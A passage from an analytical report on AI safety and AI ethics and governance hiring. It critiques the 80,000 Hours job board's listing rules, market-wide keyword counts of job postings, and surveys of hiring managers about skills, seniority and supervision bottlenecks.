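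He also said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Raemon objected that this still relied mainly on OpenAI's own descriptions, after the company had broken at least one clear promise.

The critics were right that team descriptions are weak evidence. OpenAI relabelled its abuse-detection jobs as AI safety when it moved them to a new team, so a rule based on teams could have excluded such a job one year and included it the next. Barnes's test of published research is better because it uses evidence from outside the advertisement, although a change in a team would take a year to show up in the results.

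Others in the discussion argued mainly about the effects of listing the jobs. JackM said that OpenAI would fill them anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. Elizabeth asked who would do excellent safety work at OpenAI but need a job board to learn that it was hiring. Jeff Kaufman, who thought that a job could be worth listing even at a harmful organisation, conceded that there might be no such person. Elizabeth's question gives a good reason to doubt that the listings were useful, but it would also apply to most jobs at famous companies.

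Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested separating employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to support from a longer list of jobs that might be worthwhile, because many readers would take any listing as approval of the employer. Habryka went further and compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful. Barnes did not split the board but rewrote its note about OpenAI twice. By 8 August, the note described OpenAI as a "frontier" rather than a "leading" company, used "post" where it had previously used "recommend" for certain jobs there, and mentioned concerns about doing harm and about how OpenAI treated its staff. Raemon called the changes an improvement.

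The board later said it generally does not list jobs that make models more capable at any of the leading AI companies. Barnes said he would not list a job he believed was harmful, even if a more careful person might do less damage in it. Geoffrey Miller, a critic of the companies, objected that if nobody can align AI far more capable than people, all safety research at companies trying to build it only makes them look responsible. In his view, these companies would have no AI safety jobs to count.

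Thomas Gieryn described scientists drawing boundaries around their own profession, whereas 80,000 Hours drew one between jobs at another organisation, OpenAI. Its choices affected later counts of the board's postings. An OpenAI product job could count towards the total in 2023 but not in 2025. A security job still counted, because Barnes believed that keeping models from leaking was good for the world. The finding that 48.7% of the companies' postings involved information security therefore partly reflects that belief. The OpenAI rule cannot explain all of it, since the figure for Anthropic alone was nearly as high, but the board also selected which Anthropic jobs to list.

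The rule also affects comparisons over time. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. It presented this as a hiring trend and did not mention that it had tightened its rule for OpenAI during that year. OpenAI may really have advertised fewer safety jobs after it closed its Superalignment team, but the stricter rule could have lowered the count by itself.

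The board's rules kept changing. During 2025 it raised its standard for jobs unrelated to AI. In July 2026, after the three-year study had ended, it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explained that recent progress had convinced Barnes that AI could transform the world within five years. These changes do not directly affect which AI jobs qualify, but they would make AI's share of all listings a poor measure of anything except the board's priorities.

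### Do leaders need a research background?

In the three-year study, the analyst also found 349 leadership postings, with titles containing words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director", "President", "Founder" or "Board", excluding assistants to people in those roles. Management appeared in 52.4% of these postings, operations in 35.5%, policy in 33.8% and strategy in 27.2%. Research appeared in only 8.6%, information security in 6% and software engineering in 2.9%. The analyst concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong way to meet the need for leaders.

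A missing skill tag doesn't mean that an applicant could do without the skill. The board tags only the most important skills, and usually gives a posting one or two tags. Nearly half of the jobs with titles like "Director" and "Head" had no management tag, yet almost all of them must have involved managing something.

The choice of titles is a second problem, because "Chief" includes chiefs of staff, who mostly help someone else lead, and "Head" includes heads of communications or finance. The search also missed titles that people who lead research often have. FAR.AI advertised for a "Research Lead", the UK institute advertised for an alignment "workstream lead", and METR listed its research leads under "Member of Technical Staff".

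Across the whole job board, 148 postings had both the research and management tags. Only about 30 of the 349 leadership postings had the research tag, so at least 118 of the 148, or four in five, were outside the group that the analyst called leadership. The study found few research leaders partly because it excluded these jobs.

The analyst did warn that many leaders might need some technical knowledge and that readers should not rely heavily on the result. The study's closing advice was less cautious. Some of it still seems sensible, because organisations clearly want people who can manage, run operations and deal with policy, and training programmes that prepare people only for research will not produce enough of them. Whether a research background helps someone lead an AI safety organisation is a separate question, and looking up the careers of the people who got the 349 jobs would be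 a much better way to answer it.

### Seniority and time open in 2026

Two smaller counts from 2026 avoid the board's selection of jobs by using postings directly from employers' hiring systems. Both are weak evidence, but they cover things the skill tags do not.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 jobs open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. It counted a job as open to beginners if the title included a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 6% of the jobs qualified, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic, which it counted separately, had a similar share of jobs for beginners.

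Six percent of the 69 postings is about four jobs, so two more fellowships would have raised the share to more than 8%. Only 11 postings gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The eight organisations were included because a computer could easily read their hiring systems, which replaces one kind of selection with another.

The snapshot and 80,000 Hours define experience levels differently, so this result may not contradict the 80,000 Hours finding that junior and mid-career jobs were the most common. A job that asks for three years' experience counts as junior on the 80,000 Hours board but as closed to beginners in the snapshot. Both found few jobs for people with no experience, which is probably the safer conclusion.

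The second count comes from a specialist job board that collects postings daily from 94 companies. Its operator measured how long 500 postings stayed online before they disappeared. The median was 46 days. A quarter were gone within 19 days, and another quarter were still up after 110.

| Type of work | Median days open |
|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 |
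| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 |
| Red teaming and safeguards | 52 |
| Human data and annotation | 74 |

Post-training turns a general language model into a usable assistant, and much of the work is ordinary product development. The operator suggested that these jobs close quickly because employers already have candidates in mind and advertise mostly as a formality. Employers could equally be getting hundreds of good applications in the first week. A posting can also disappear because the company cancelled the job or changed its website. The 500 exclude jobs that were still open, so the true median time open is probably longer.

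Jobs that stay open longer are more likely to appear in a count taken on a single day. If a company advertised equal numbers of safeguards and alignment jobs over a year, and the safeguards jobs stayed open for 52 days and the alignment jobs for 41, a list from one day would on average contain about a quarter more safeguards jobs. That difference is too small to explain Safeguards' widest lead on Anthropic's March 2026 list, 22 openings to 4, but it could explain most of the narrowest, 12 to 9.

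## Counts from the whole labour market: ethics, governance and privacy roles

The 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs in three years. Researchers who search the whole US labour market for AI jobs involving ethics or governance find more than 100,000 postings in one year. Many of the employers are banks, insurers and consultancies that a specialist board would have little reason to list. Their postings are useful evidence on the ethics of current AI systems and the everyday governance that keeps a company within the law, two concerns that safety organisations often leave to others.

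### Four million postings

In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) searched Lightcast's records of US job postings from 2018 to 2023 for 72 keywords that mark a job as AI-related, and found 4,457,851 postings. They then searched those postings for 30 ethics keywords, such as fairness, privacy and bias, and 58 governance keywords, such as compliance, risk management and oversight. They drafted both lists using suggestions from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then added terms from earlier research and revised the lists over several rounds.

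The search found 388,107 postings with ethics keywords, 367,439 with governance keywords and 114,913 with both. The two larger counts almost certainly include the shared postings, although the paper presents the numbers in a Venn diagram and its text doesn't specify this. Wiese and colleagues report that about 6% of AI postings had such skills in 2018 and about 10% in 2023. If the larger counts excluded the shared postings, the six-year averages would be 11.3% for ethics and 10.8% for governance, both above the 2023 share. If they included them, the averages would be 8.7% and 8.2%, between the 2018 and 2023 shares.

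The shared postings therefore make up 29.6% of the ethics group and 31.3% of the governance group. About 641,000 postings, 14.4% of the AI total, had at least one kind of keyword. That share is higher than either figure in the reported rise from 6% to 10%, so the rise must describe each kind separately rather than both together.

Wiese and colleagues conclude that ethics and governance are distinct professions, since most postings belong to only one group. But if the two sets of keywords were independent, about 32,000 postings would contain both, and the actual number is 3.6 times that. Some of the excess probably comes from long postings, which list more skills of every kind. The overlap also depends on how the researchers divided the keywords. They gave privacy as an example for ethics and compliance as an example for governance, but a lawyer who handles compliance with privacy law does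 both.

What all these totals mean depends on the keywords, which outsiders can't check because Lightcast's contract stopped the researchers from publishing the final lists. Wiese and colleagues explain that the jobs require skills such as "privacy law" or "fairness", and that most people in them would not have a title like "AI Ethics Manager". A data scientist can therefore count as an AI ethics professional if the posting mentions privacy law. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate specialists from people for whom ethics is a small part of the job.

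Their definition of AI work is broad too. The categories behind the 72 keywords include automation, data mining and DevOps, a way of organising how software is built and released. A DevOps engineer at an insurance company who has to follow compliance rules might count as an AI governance professional without working on AI.

### Which skills stand out

To find out what distinguishes these jobs, Wiese and colleagues used the location quotient. Economists normally use it to measure how far a region specialises in an industry. Here it measures how common a skill is in one group of postings compared with all postings:

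LQ = (k / n) ÷ (P / N)

For ethics, n is the number of AI ethics postings, and k is how many of them list the skill. N is the number of all postings, and P is how many of those list the skill. In the paper's example, a skill appears in 4% of AI ethics postings and 1% of all postings, so its location quotient is 4. Wiese and colleagues treat any skill with a quotient above 1 as a core competency.

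Six groups of skills stood out in both ethics and governance postings: business leadership, business management, financial regulation, policy analysis, legal compliance and risk management. Ethics postings also leaned towards technical and research skills, including cybersecurity, financial modelling and general science. Governance postings leaned towards management skills, including project management, people management and business operations. Ethics skills were most common among computer and information research scientists, appearing in 4.95% of all US postings for that occupation in 2023, compared with 2.69% for data scientists.

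The governance skills were most common among financial specialists, but the exact figures are unreliable. In the accepted manuscript of *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, the governance table has the same five percentages as the ethics table, in the same order, beside a different list of occupations. Somebody probably copied the column by mistake.

The comparison with all postings is a more serious problem, because "all postings" includes those for drivers, nurses and cooks. If a skill appeared in 4% of AI ethics postings, 4% of other AI postings and 1% of postings overall, its location quotient would be 4, even though it doesn't distinguish ethics jobs from other AI jobs. Cybersecurity and general science could easily be such skills. A comparison with the other four million AI postings would have been a better way to identify what sets ethics jobs apart within AI.

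Some results are also circular. The "regulation and legal compliance" group includes data ethics and knowledge of privacy laws, which are very close to the search terms used to select the postings, so a high quotient for that group partly reflects how the sample was chosen. The manuscript lists the leading skill groups alphabetically without their quotients, so readers can't tell whether a quotient was barely above 1 or as high as 20.

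The governance search seems to have caught a good deal of unrelated work. Environmental regulation is among the leading skills on the governance list, which few people would expect of an AI governance job. It more likely comes from ordinary compliance work at companies that also use automation.

The same measure also applies to the overlap between the two groups. Ethics keywords appear in 31.3% of governance postings and 8.7% of all AI postings, a quotient of 3.6. This quotient compares AI jobs only with other AI jobs. It suggests that ethics and governance are closely related parts of the labour market, even if most postings mention only one of them.

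### Finance, and the fall in 2023

Wiese and colleagues found the strongest demand in finance and in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. The table shows the percentage of each industry's postings that include each kind of skill.

| Industry | Ethics, 2018 | Ethics, 2022 | Ethics, 2023 | Governance, 2018 | Governance, 2022 | Governance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
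| Finance and insurance | 0.26% | 0.66% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 1.04% | 0.83% |
| Information | 0.35% | 0.65% | 0.63% | 0.29% | 0.51% | 0.53% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.54% | 0.27% | 0.53% | 0.49% |
| Manufacturing | 0.24% | 0.46% | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.30% |

Finance led in governance every year. Banks and insurers are heavily regulated, so they have reason to hire people who can explain to an inspector how a model decides on loans. But "risk management" and "compliance" were standard phrases in banking long before banks used much AI. If both terms stayed on the final list, finance would have led even with no more interest in governing AI than other industries had.

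The table also helps explain why ethics and governance postings rose from 6% to 10% of AI postings. In 2023 AI postings fell almost to their 2018 level, but ethics and governance postings fell less, so their share rose partly because employers advertised fewer other AI jobs. As a share of all postings, demand in these industries mostly stagnated or fell that year. The growth between 2018 and 2022 is better evidence of new demand, because AI hiring as a whole was also expanding.

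### Ten percent or half a percent

Other researchers searched for explicit phrases instead of broad skills and found far fewer jobs. *Few Employers Ask for "Ethical AI" Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023), which also used Lightcast's data, counted US postings in the first half of 2023 that combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Only 0.47% of 113,568 AI postings, or about 530, did so. The health insurer Humana advertised the most, followed by technology and professional services firms.

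Lightcast was working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on a comparison between countries. According to The Star's *OECD* (2023), the OECD found ethics keywords in an average of 0.4% of AI postings across 14 countries in 2022. In the United States, the share had risen from 0.1% in 2019 to 0.5%.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) used data from the job site Indeed to look for terms including "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety" in 22 countries. On average, they appeared in 0.9% of AI postings, up from almost none in 2019. Among US occupations, the share was highest in law, at 3.5%, followed by finance and research at 2.3% each. Postings for technology jobs tended to mention AI without these terms.

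A group of skills called "AI ethics, governance, and regulations" appeared in 0.05% of all US job postings in 2025, according to Lightcast figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics. AI skills of any kind appeared in 2.56%, so the ethics and governance group appeared in about 2% of AI postings, or very roughly 20,000 jobs.

| Count | Period | What qualified a posting | Share of US AI postings |
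|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | 2023 | Any of 30 ethics keywords, or any of 58 governance keywords | About 10% for each list |
| Bittle | First half of 2023 | "AI" combined with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy" | 0.47% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Year to March 2025 | Phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety" | 1% |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | A skill in Lightcast's ethics, governance and regulation group | About 2% |

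Wiese and colleagues used the same provider's data as Bittle, for the same country and an overlapping period, yet one result is about twenty times the other. Both could be right, because Bittle counted employers that use a particular vocabulary, while Wiese and colleagues counted AI jobs that touch on a wide range of legal and ethical subjects. An employer could advertise for someone to check a lending model for racial bias without using the phrase "responsible AI".

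The low figures don't support the conclusions their publishers draw. Bittle argued that concern about ethical AI had not yet reached every level of companies, and Indeed Hiring Lab suggested that companies may be investing too little in reducing risk if the ideal share is above 1%. But the frequency of a phrase in job advertisements can't measure investment, and there is no reason to expect a well-run company to use the phrase in any particular share of its postings.

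All the counts that cover several years show that demand grew, but they show different rates of growth. The explicit phrases became four or five times as common in US postings within about four years, while the broader skills became less than twice as common in five. New vocabulary is a likely reason for the difference. Companies were already hiring for privacy and compliance work in 2018, and some have since started to call part of that work responsible AI.

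Indeed Hiring Lab also found no correlation between stricter national regulation and more of these postings. It suggested that companies might post these jobs to protect their reputations, and noted that multinationals often publish nearly the same advertisement in several countries. This would hide the effect of any one country's laws, so the result is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't matter.

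Lightcast's categories make the trend harder to follow. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI-related skill, including skills in ethics and governance, and updates its list of skills every year. A posting for a lawyer can therefore count as an AI job because it mentions AI governance, and some of the growth in the count may come from skills added to the list.

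Single words can also mislead. In *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, written for Lightcast, Magrini (2026) reports that demand for "trustworthiness" in AI postings had risen by over 6,000% since early 2022. The median advertised salary for these jobs rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025. Magrini concludes that employers will pay a large premium for trustworthy AI workers. It seems more likely that the word's meaning changed. In 2022 it may mostly have described honest employees, and by 2025 reliable AI systems, which well-paid engineers are hired to build.

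### The people who do only this work

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, read postings one at a time. Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and another job site for titles such as "AI ethics lead" and "fairness researcher". They found so few relevant jobs that they added postings from mailing lists and 80,000 Hours, for a total of 79. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Wiese and colleagues counted more than 100,000 US postings a year in the same period, which suggests that dedicated specialists were rare among them.

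Rismani and Moon sorted the jobs into seven occupations. Technical researchers had the most postings, with 24, followed by researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences, with 14. Data scientists had ten, engineers eight and managers seven. Policy analysts and directors had four each, too few to say much about either occupation.

The technical researchers are the most relevant to the boundaries of AI safety, because employers wanted them to work on fairness, explainability, safety, alignment, privacy and how to audit AI systems. The engineers would build tools to test for bias, safety and alignment problems. Rismani and Moon didn't report how many postings combined these subjects, so some of the 24 may have been purely about alignment and others purely about fairness. They still treated all of them as one occupation. Most employers wanted a PhD in computer science or a related field,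 and often listed experience of AI ethics as an advantage rather than a requirement.

All Tech Is Human, which promotes careers in responsible technology, divides the field in a similar way in *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*. It groups AI safety engineers and machine learning ethics researchers together as "technical guardians" and puts people who make sure that AI systems comply with regulations in a separate category. On this view, the important division is between work on the models and work on the rules.

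The interviews also showed a gap between the people employers advertised for and the people they had. Employers who mentioned a degree in postings for managers mostly wanted one in a technical subject such as computer science. The five managers Rismani and Moon interviewed all had at least a master's degree, but most had finished their studies in subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy and had taught themselves about AI ethics. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the skills listed in a posting can poorly describe the person who gets the job.

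### AI governance inside privacy jobs

Privacy offices are the clearest example of companies giving AI governance to people they already employ for something else. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* took postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. Each had a privacy-related search term in its title and described some responsibility for privacy. Of these postings, 51% mention AI, but only 68 of the 1,143 job titles, or 6%, include the term "AI".

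Some of those titles show employers adding AI to an existing job. "Global Privacy Counsel", for example, became "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", and "VP, Product Privacy" became "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal". Employers still mainly wanted the skills of the older profession. The most common privacy certificate came up 373 times, and a certificate in AI governance only 16 times.

The true extent of the change is somewhere between 6% and 51%. A posting can mention AI only to describe the company, or because the company uses AI to sort applications. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around mentions of AI in several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. In 52% of them, the work involved building or directly using AI. About 14% mentioned AI only as a recruiting tool, and roughly a quarter didn't make clear what the AI was for. The mix varied greatly between occupations,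 so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for privacy jobs, but they are a good reason not to count every mention of AI as a job duty.

The privacy researchers also used software to sort the postings into 18 topics by wording. Two topics were mainly about AI: monitoring the risks of AI models and giving legal advice on AI products. Together they accounted for 5.6% of the postings, close to the share with "AI" in the title. About one privacy job in eighteen therefore seems to have had AI as a main subject, and a larger but unknown number included some responsibility for it.

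Their method had the same trouble with the word "trust" as Lightcast had with "trustworthiness". One small topic is labelled "data stewardship", and the researchers interpret it as a sign of ethical responsibility for clients' data. But its most typical words include "fiduciary", "estate", "insurance" and "trusts", so the postings look more like ads for jobs at banks that manage family trusts.

*Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* shows that many privacy employers now expect their staff to know something about AI, and that some have formally made those staff responsible for governing it. It can't show that AI governance is failing to become a separate occupation, because the researchers searched for privacy titles and would have missed an "AI governance manager" unless the title also mentioned privacy or a related term. They acknowledge this, and also that they had no comparison group, so AI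 might have been mentioned just as often in postings for accountants that summer.

### Two fields or two search methods?

Very few of the jobs in these counts resemble those on the 80,000 Hours board. The simplest explanation is that the board lists far fewer jobs. It listed about 1,200 AI jobs a year, while Wiese and colleagues found an average of about 107,000 with ethics or governance skills. Even if every job on the board had been in their data, those jobs would have made up only about 1% of the total, so AI safety hiring could double without visibly changing a market-wide chart.

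The data also cover different times and places. Wiese and colleagues' data end in December 2023, and the three-year study of the board began in March of that year, so the two overlap by less than ten months. Wiese and colleagues studied US postings, so their data could not include the board's largest public employer, the UK AI Security Institute.

The selection methods would separate the two groups even in the same country and year. Staff at 80,000 Hours choose jobs by their purpose, so they would leave out a bank's compliance officer whatever skills the job required. Lightcast's software searches for the names of skills, regardless of why the employer wants them. When the Alignment Research Center advertised for mathematicians in 2023, it had little reason to mention compliance, privacy or fairness, so a keyword search would probably have missed the job, even though its purpose was to make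 AI systems honest. OpenAI's job for a safety and privacy researcher might have qualified under both methods.

A better search would find more governance jobs, but the evidence still points to two different fields. A privacy lawyer needs to know data protection law and how to work with a company's departments, while MIRI's governance researchers design policies for AI systems that nobody has built yet. The median salary in the privacy postings that gave one was $135,425, while Anthropic's weapons and fraud specialists start at $245,000. These jobs are all described as "governance" or "policy", but few of the people in them could exchange jobs without retraining.

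For technical ethics research, the separation looks much more like a product of the search method. Rismani and Moon read the postings themselves and found fairness and alignment within one occupation, and they needed a job board run by people worried about catastrophic risk to find enough postings. A researcher who can test a model for bias has many of the skills needed to test it for deception. The market-wide counts can't show how often employers treat the two as the same job, because the counts mix a few hundred such researchers with hundreds of thousands of analysts, managers and lawyers. To find out, someone would have to apply both selection methods to the same set of postings and read the duties of the jobs that only one method selects.

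## What employers say when asked directly

Job postings leave out the jobs that employers never advertise and the qualities they find hard to put into words, but employers can describe both if asked. In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, surveyed 38 people about what their organisations were looking for.

### The 2025 survey

Barnes (2025) calls the respondents hiring managers in the title, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, but describes them in the text as people running top organisations. The difference matters because the head of a large organisation may never read an application. The original newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, has the same findings. Neither version includes the question wording, the response rate, the employers' names or the number of people who gave each answer, so readers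 have to rely on Barnes's impression of the replies.

Barnes and Todd asked whom the organisations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. Respondents emphasised working in public, such as by writing posts or building things with AI and sharing them, because employers can then see that someone can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. They also recommended going to events, especially in Washington. One to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty for a policy job. For work outside technical research, several respondents thought a talented person could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship.

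Employers had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Some of these shortages have causes outside AI safety. The EU AI Office, for example, can hire only EU citizens, which rules out well-qualified Americans.

A quality can be hard to find even if few jobs require it. An organisation needs only one chief of staff, so the shortage of candidates for that role would hardly affect a count of postings, even if the vacancy held back everyone else's work. Barnes concluded that applicants often don't need a niche skill set. That may be true of most jobs, but knowing both Mandarin and AI safety is a very niche combination.

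### A shortage of supervisors

A study from the end of 2025 helps explain why an employer with money and plenty of applicants may still not hire. MATS Research, which trains newcomers by pairing them with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, but few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, and the report rarely indicates how many interviewees held a particular view.

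According to MATS, the main bottleneck is a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of mentoring suffers. Once an organisation has used up this capacity, more money doesn't help it train more people, so it looks for candidates who can choose their own research problems and work independently from the start. Employers are cautious because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision. The evidence they trust most, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a respected colleague who has. Fellowships are useful because they let employers watch someone work for several months.

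Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had enough people to supervise new staff but could not get permission to create the jobs.

MATS also found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The product engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies rely heavily on existing engineers for these jobs because those engineers already know the company's systems. A company could therefore greatly expand its practical safety work while posting few vacancies. Much of the move from research to products that Google DeepMind described in 2026 would not appear in job postings.

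### Does automation raise the bar?

MATS argues that AI automation is making it harder for beginners to get hired. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, but junior engineers often accept them, and someone has to rewrite the work later. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions, check AI-generated work and direct AI systems.

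This is a believable account of coding agents in late 2025, but as a forecast it assumes that agents will keep needing correction that only experienced people can give. If agents become good judges of design too, experience could lose some of its value. Google DeepMind's decision to allow agents in coding interviews fits the claim that judgement now matters more, but it doesn't show that beginners have less of it. If MATS is right, employers are also setting up a future shortage of supervisors by turning away the beginners who would have grown into that role.

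The interviews produced six recommendations for training programmes.

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Evaluate candidates for longer | Three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision |
| Offer four-week work trials | Programmes could screen four to five times as many people, at the cost of research output |
| Standardise mentors' evaluations | Employers discount professors' praise but trust safety researchers they know |
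| Give practice in large shared codebases | Newcomers struggle to find their way around a company's code |
| Place people inside policymaking | Much of what matters about government can't be learned from reading |
| Teach broader strategy | Researchers should know which dangers are plausible and which research addresses them |

MATS acknowledges that asking for both longer evaluations and four-week trials seems paradoxical, but the trials would only identify people who suit a particular organisation. Three of the six recommendations aim to measure people better, not teach them more. Part of what employers call a talent shortage may therefore be a lack of reliable information about applicants.

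### Answers from 2017 to 2024

Employers complained about supervision well before AI agents could write much code. From 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The respondents included staff of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, as well as staff of charities working on poverty and animal welfare. The table shows how many people chose each skill in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017, 38 respondents) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018, 37 respondents).

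| Skill needed | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what matters most | 20 | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| General research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Machine learning | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

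The apparent sharp drop in the importance of judgement in 2018 probably comes from a change in the questionnaire. The 2017 option combined good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important. In 2018, forecasting ability and broad knowledge were separate options, and people who chose those no longer counted towards the first row.

In the policy row, 23 people each year thought the community needed more policy experts, but only six or seven wanted them for their own organisations. Job postings can show only the second kind of need, so someone counting these employers' vacancies in 2018 would have found little sign of a shortage that most of their leaders believed in.

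In the 2019 survey of the same leaders' forum, 33 of the 56 people invited responded. Operations fell to sixth place, while management and policy remained near the top. When respondents described what else limited their organisations, they mentioned management and the capacity to absorb new staff far more often than anything else. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer "better supervision and guidance on research priorities". MATS heard much the same six years later. Growth and automation may have worsened the supervision problem, but it already existed in 2019.

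An earlier MATS study reached a different conclusion about which researchers employers wanted. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 anonymous interviews and divided people into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" develop new theories and research programmes. "Amplifiers" know enough about the research to help but contribute mainly by managing people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, and organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers. Few employers were looking for connectors. By late 2025 iterators were still in demand, but more than half of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work.

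The low demand for connectors in 2024 partly reflects whom MATS asked. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and had little use for someone with a different plan. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People who might have started new organisations could not answer as employers.

A reader from Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the finding about AI companies. The team considered management its most important vacancy, and the reader thought the study undervalued research engineers. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team may need its next manager most and still need many more iterators. Both could be right, because an employer asked for its "greatest need" may mean the most valuable single hire or the largest number of hires, and most of these surveys leave that unclear.

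### Judgement and trust

Respondents to the 2018 survey said that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement most often decided whether they hired someone. Specific skills mattered less, which surprised 80,000 Hours. Judgement had also been among the deciding factors the year before. Yet postings mostly list specific skills. An employer can advertise for "good judgement", as OpenAI did when seeking a self-improvement researcher, but any applicant can claim to have it.

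Even the people who screen applicants may not know what they are looking for. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study based on 25 interviews, describes a recruiter whom employers had asked to select for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, with no shared definition of any of them. MATS Research defines research taste as the ability to identify promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. This is clearer, but a hiring manager would still struggle to recognise research taste in a CV.

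Initiative is hard to advertise for. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that employers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. It says candidates did not need years of experience in the field if they had done excellent work elsewhere. An employer whose posting asks for five years' experience in engineering may really want someone who won't need much help.

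Employers who can't recognise these qualities on paper have a good reason to hire people they know. One respondent to the 2017 survey thought the real bottleneck was "coming to trust and train people", and another expected their next hire to be "someone we know". These comments suggest how a job could be filled without a public search, or how a public search could have a likely winner before it began, but they don't show how often either happens. The only figure is Barnes's rough estimate that most senior hires at effective altruism organisations involve no posting.

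*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single job and others whose posts stayed empty for months. Some hiring managers found many strong candidates, and one routinely saw at least 20 per round who looked ready to advance. Others complained that applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job that they could not discuss the experience they listed. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A vacancy that stays open for months may therefore reflect an employer's caution as well as a shortage of suitable candidates.

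The study has stronger evidence about applicants than about employers. Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and most came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team. People who had found a job easily had less reason to respond. The seven interviewees on the employers' side are too few to show how common these practices are.

### Where the answers and the postings disagree

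Both kinds of evidence suggest that beginners have few openings. MATS's explanation, that employers lack supervisors, is consistent with the June 2026 snapshot, in which hardly any jobs were open to beginners. Experienced people are also scarce outside AI safety. In Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), 35% of UK organisations had trouble filling AI jobs, and senior posts were especially hard to fill.

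Surveys and job postings also partly agree about information security. When Justen, Base and Li (2023) asked 54 AI safety experts which groups the field should do more to reach, the 19 who replied ranked security experts first. AI companies later asked for security skills in almost half of their postings on the 80,000 Hours board. But Barnes did not mention security among the hardest skills to find in 2025. The shortage may have eased, or few of the 38 respondents may have run organisations with models to protect.

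The surveys and the postings disagree more clearly about software development. It ranked near the bottom of the 2017 and 2018 surveys, but about a fifth of the postings on the job board from 2023 to 2026 had the software engineering tag. Both the employers and the research changed between those dates. 80,000 Hours also thought that skills scored low mainly because the community already had plenty of people with them. Postings show which skills employers want, while these surveys mostly show which skills they expect to lack. An organisation that easily hires ten engineers but can't find a chief of staff will have advertised mainly for engineers, even though it would report the chief of staff as its main shortage.

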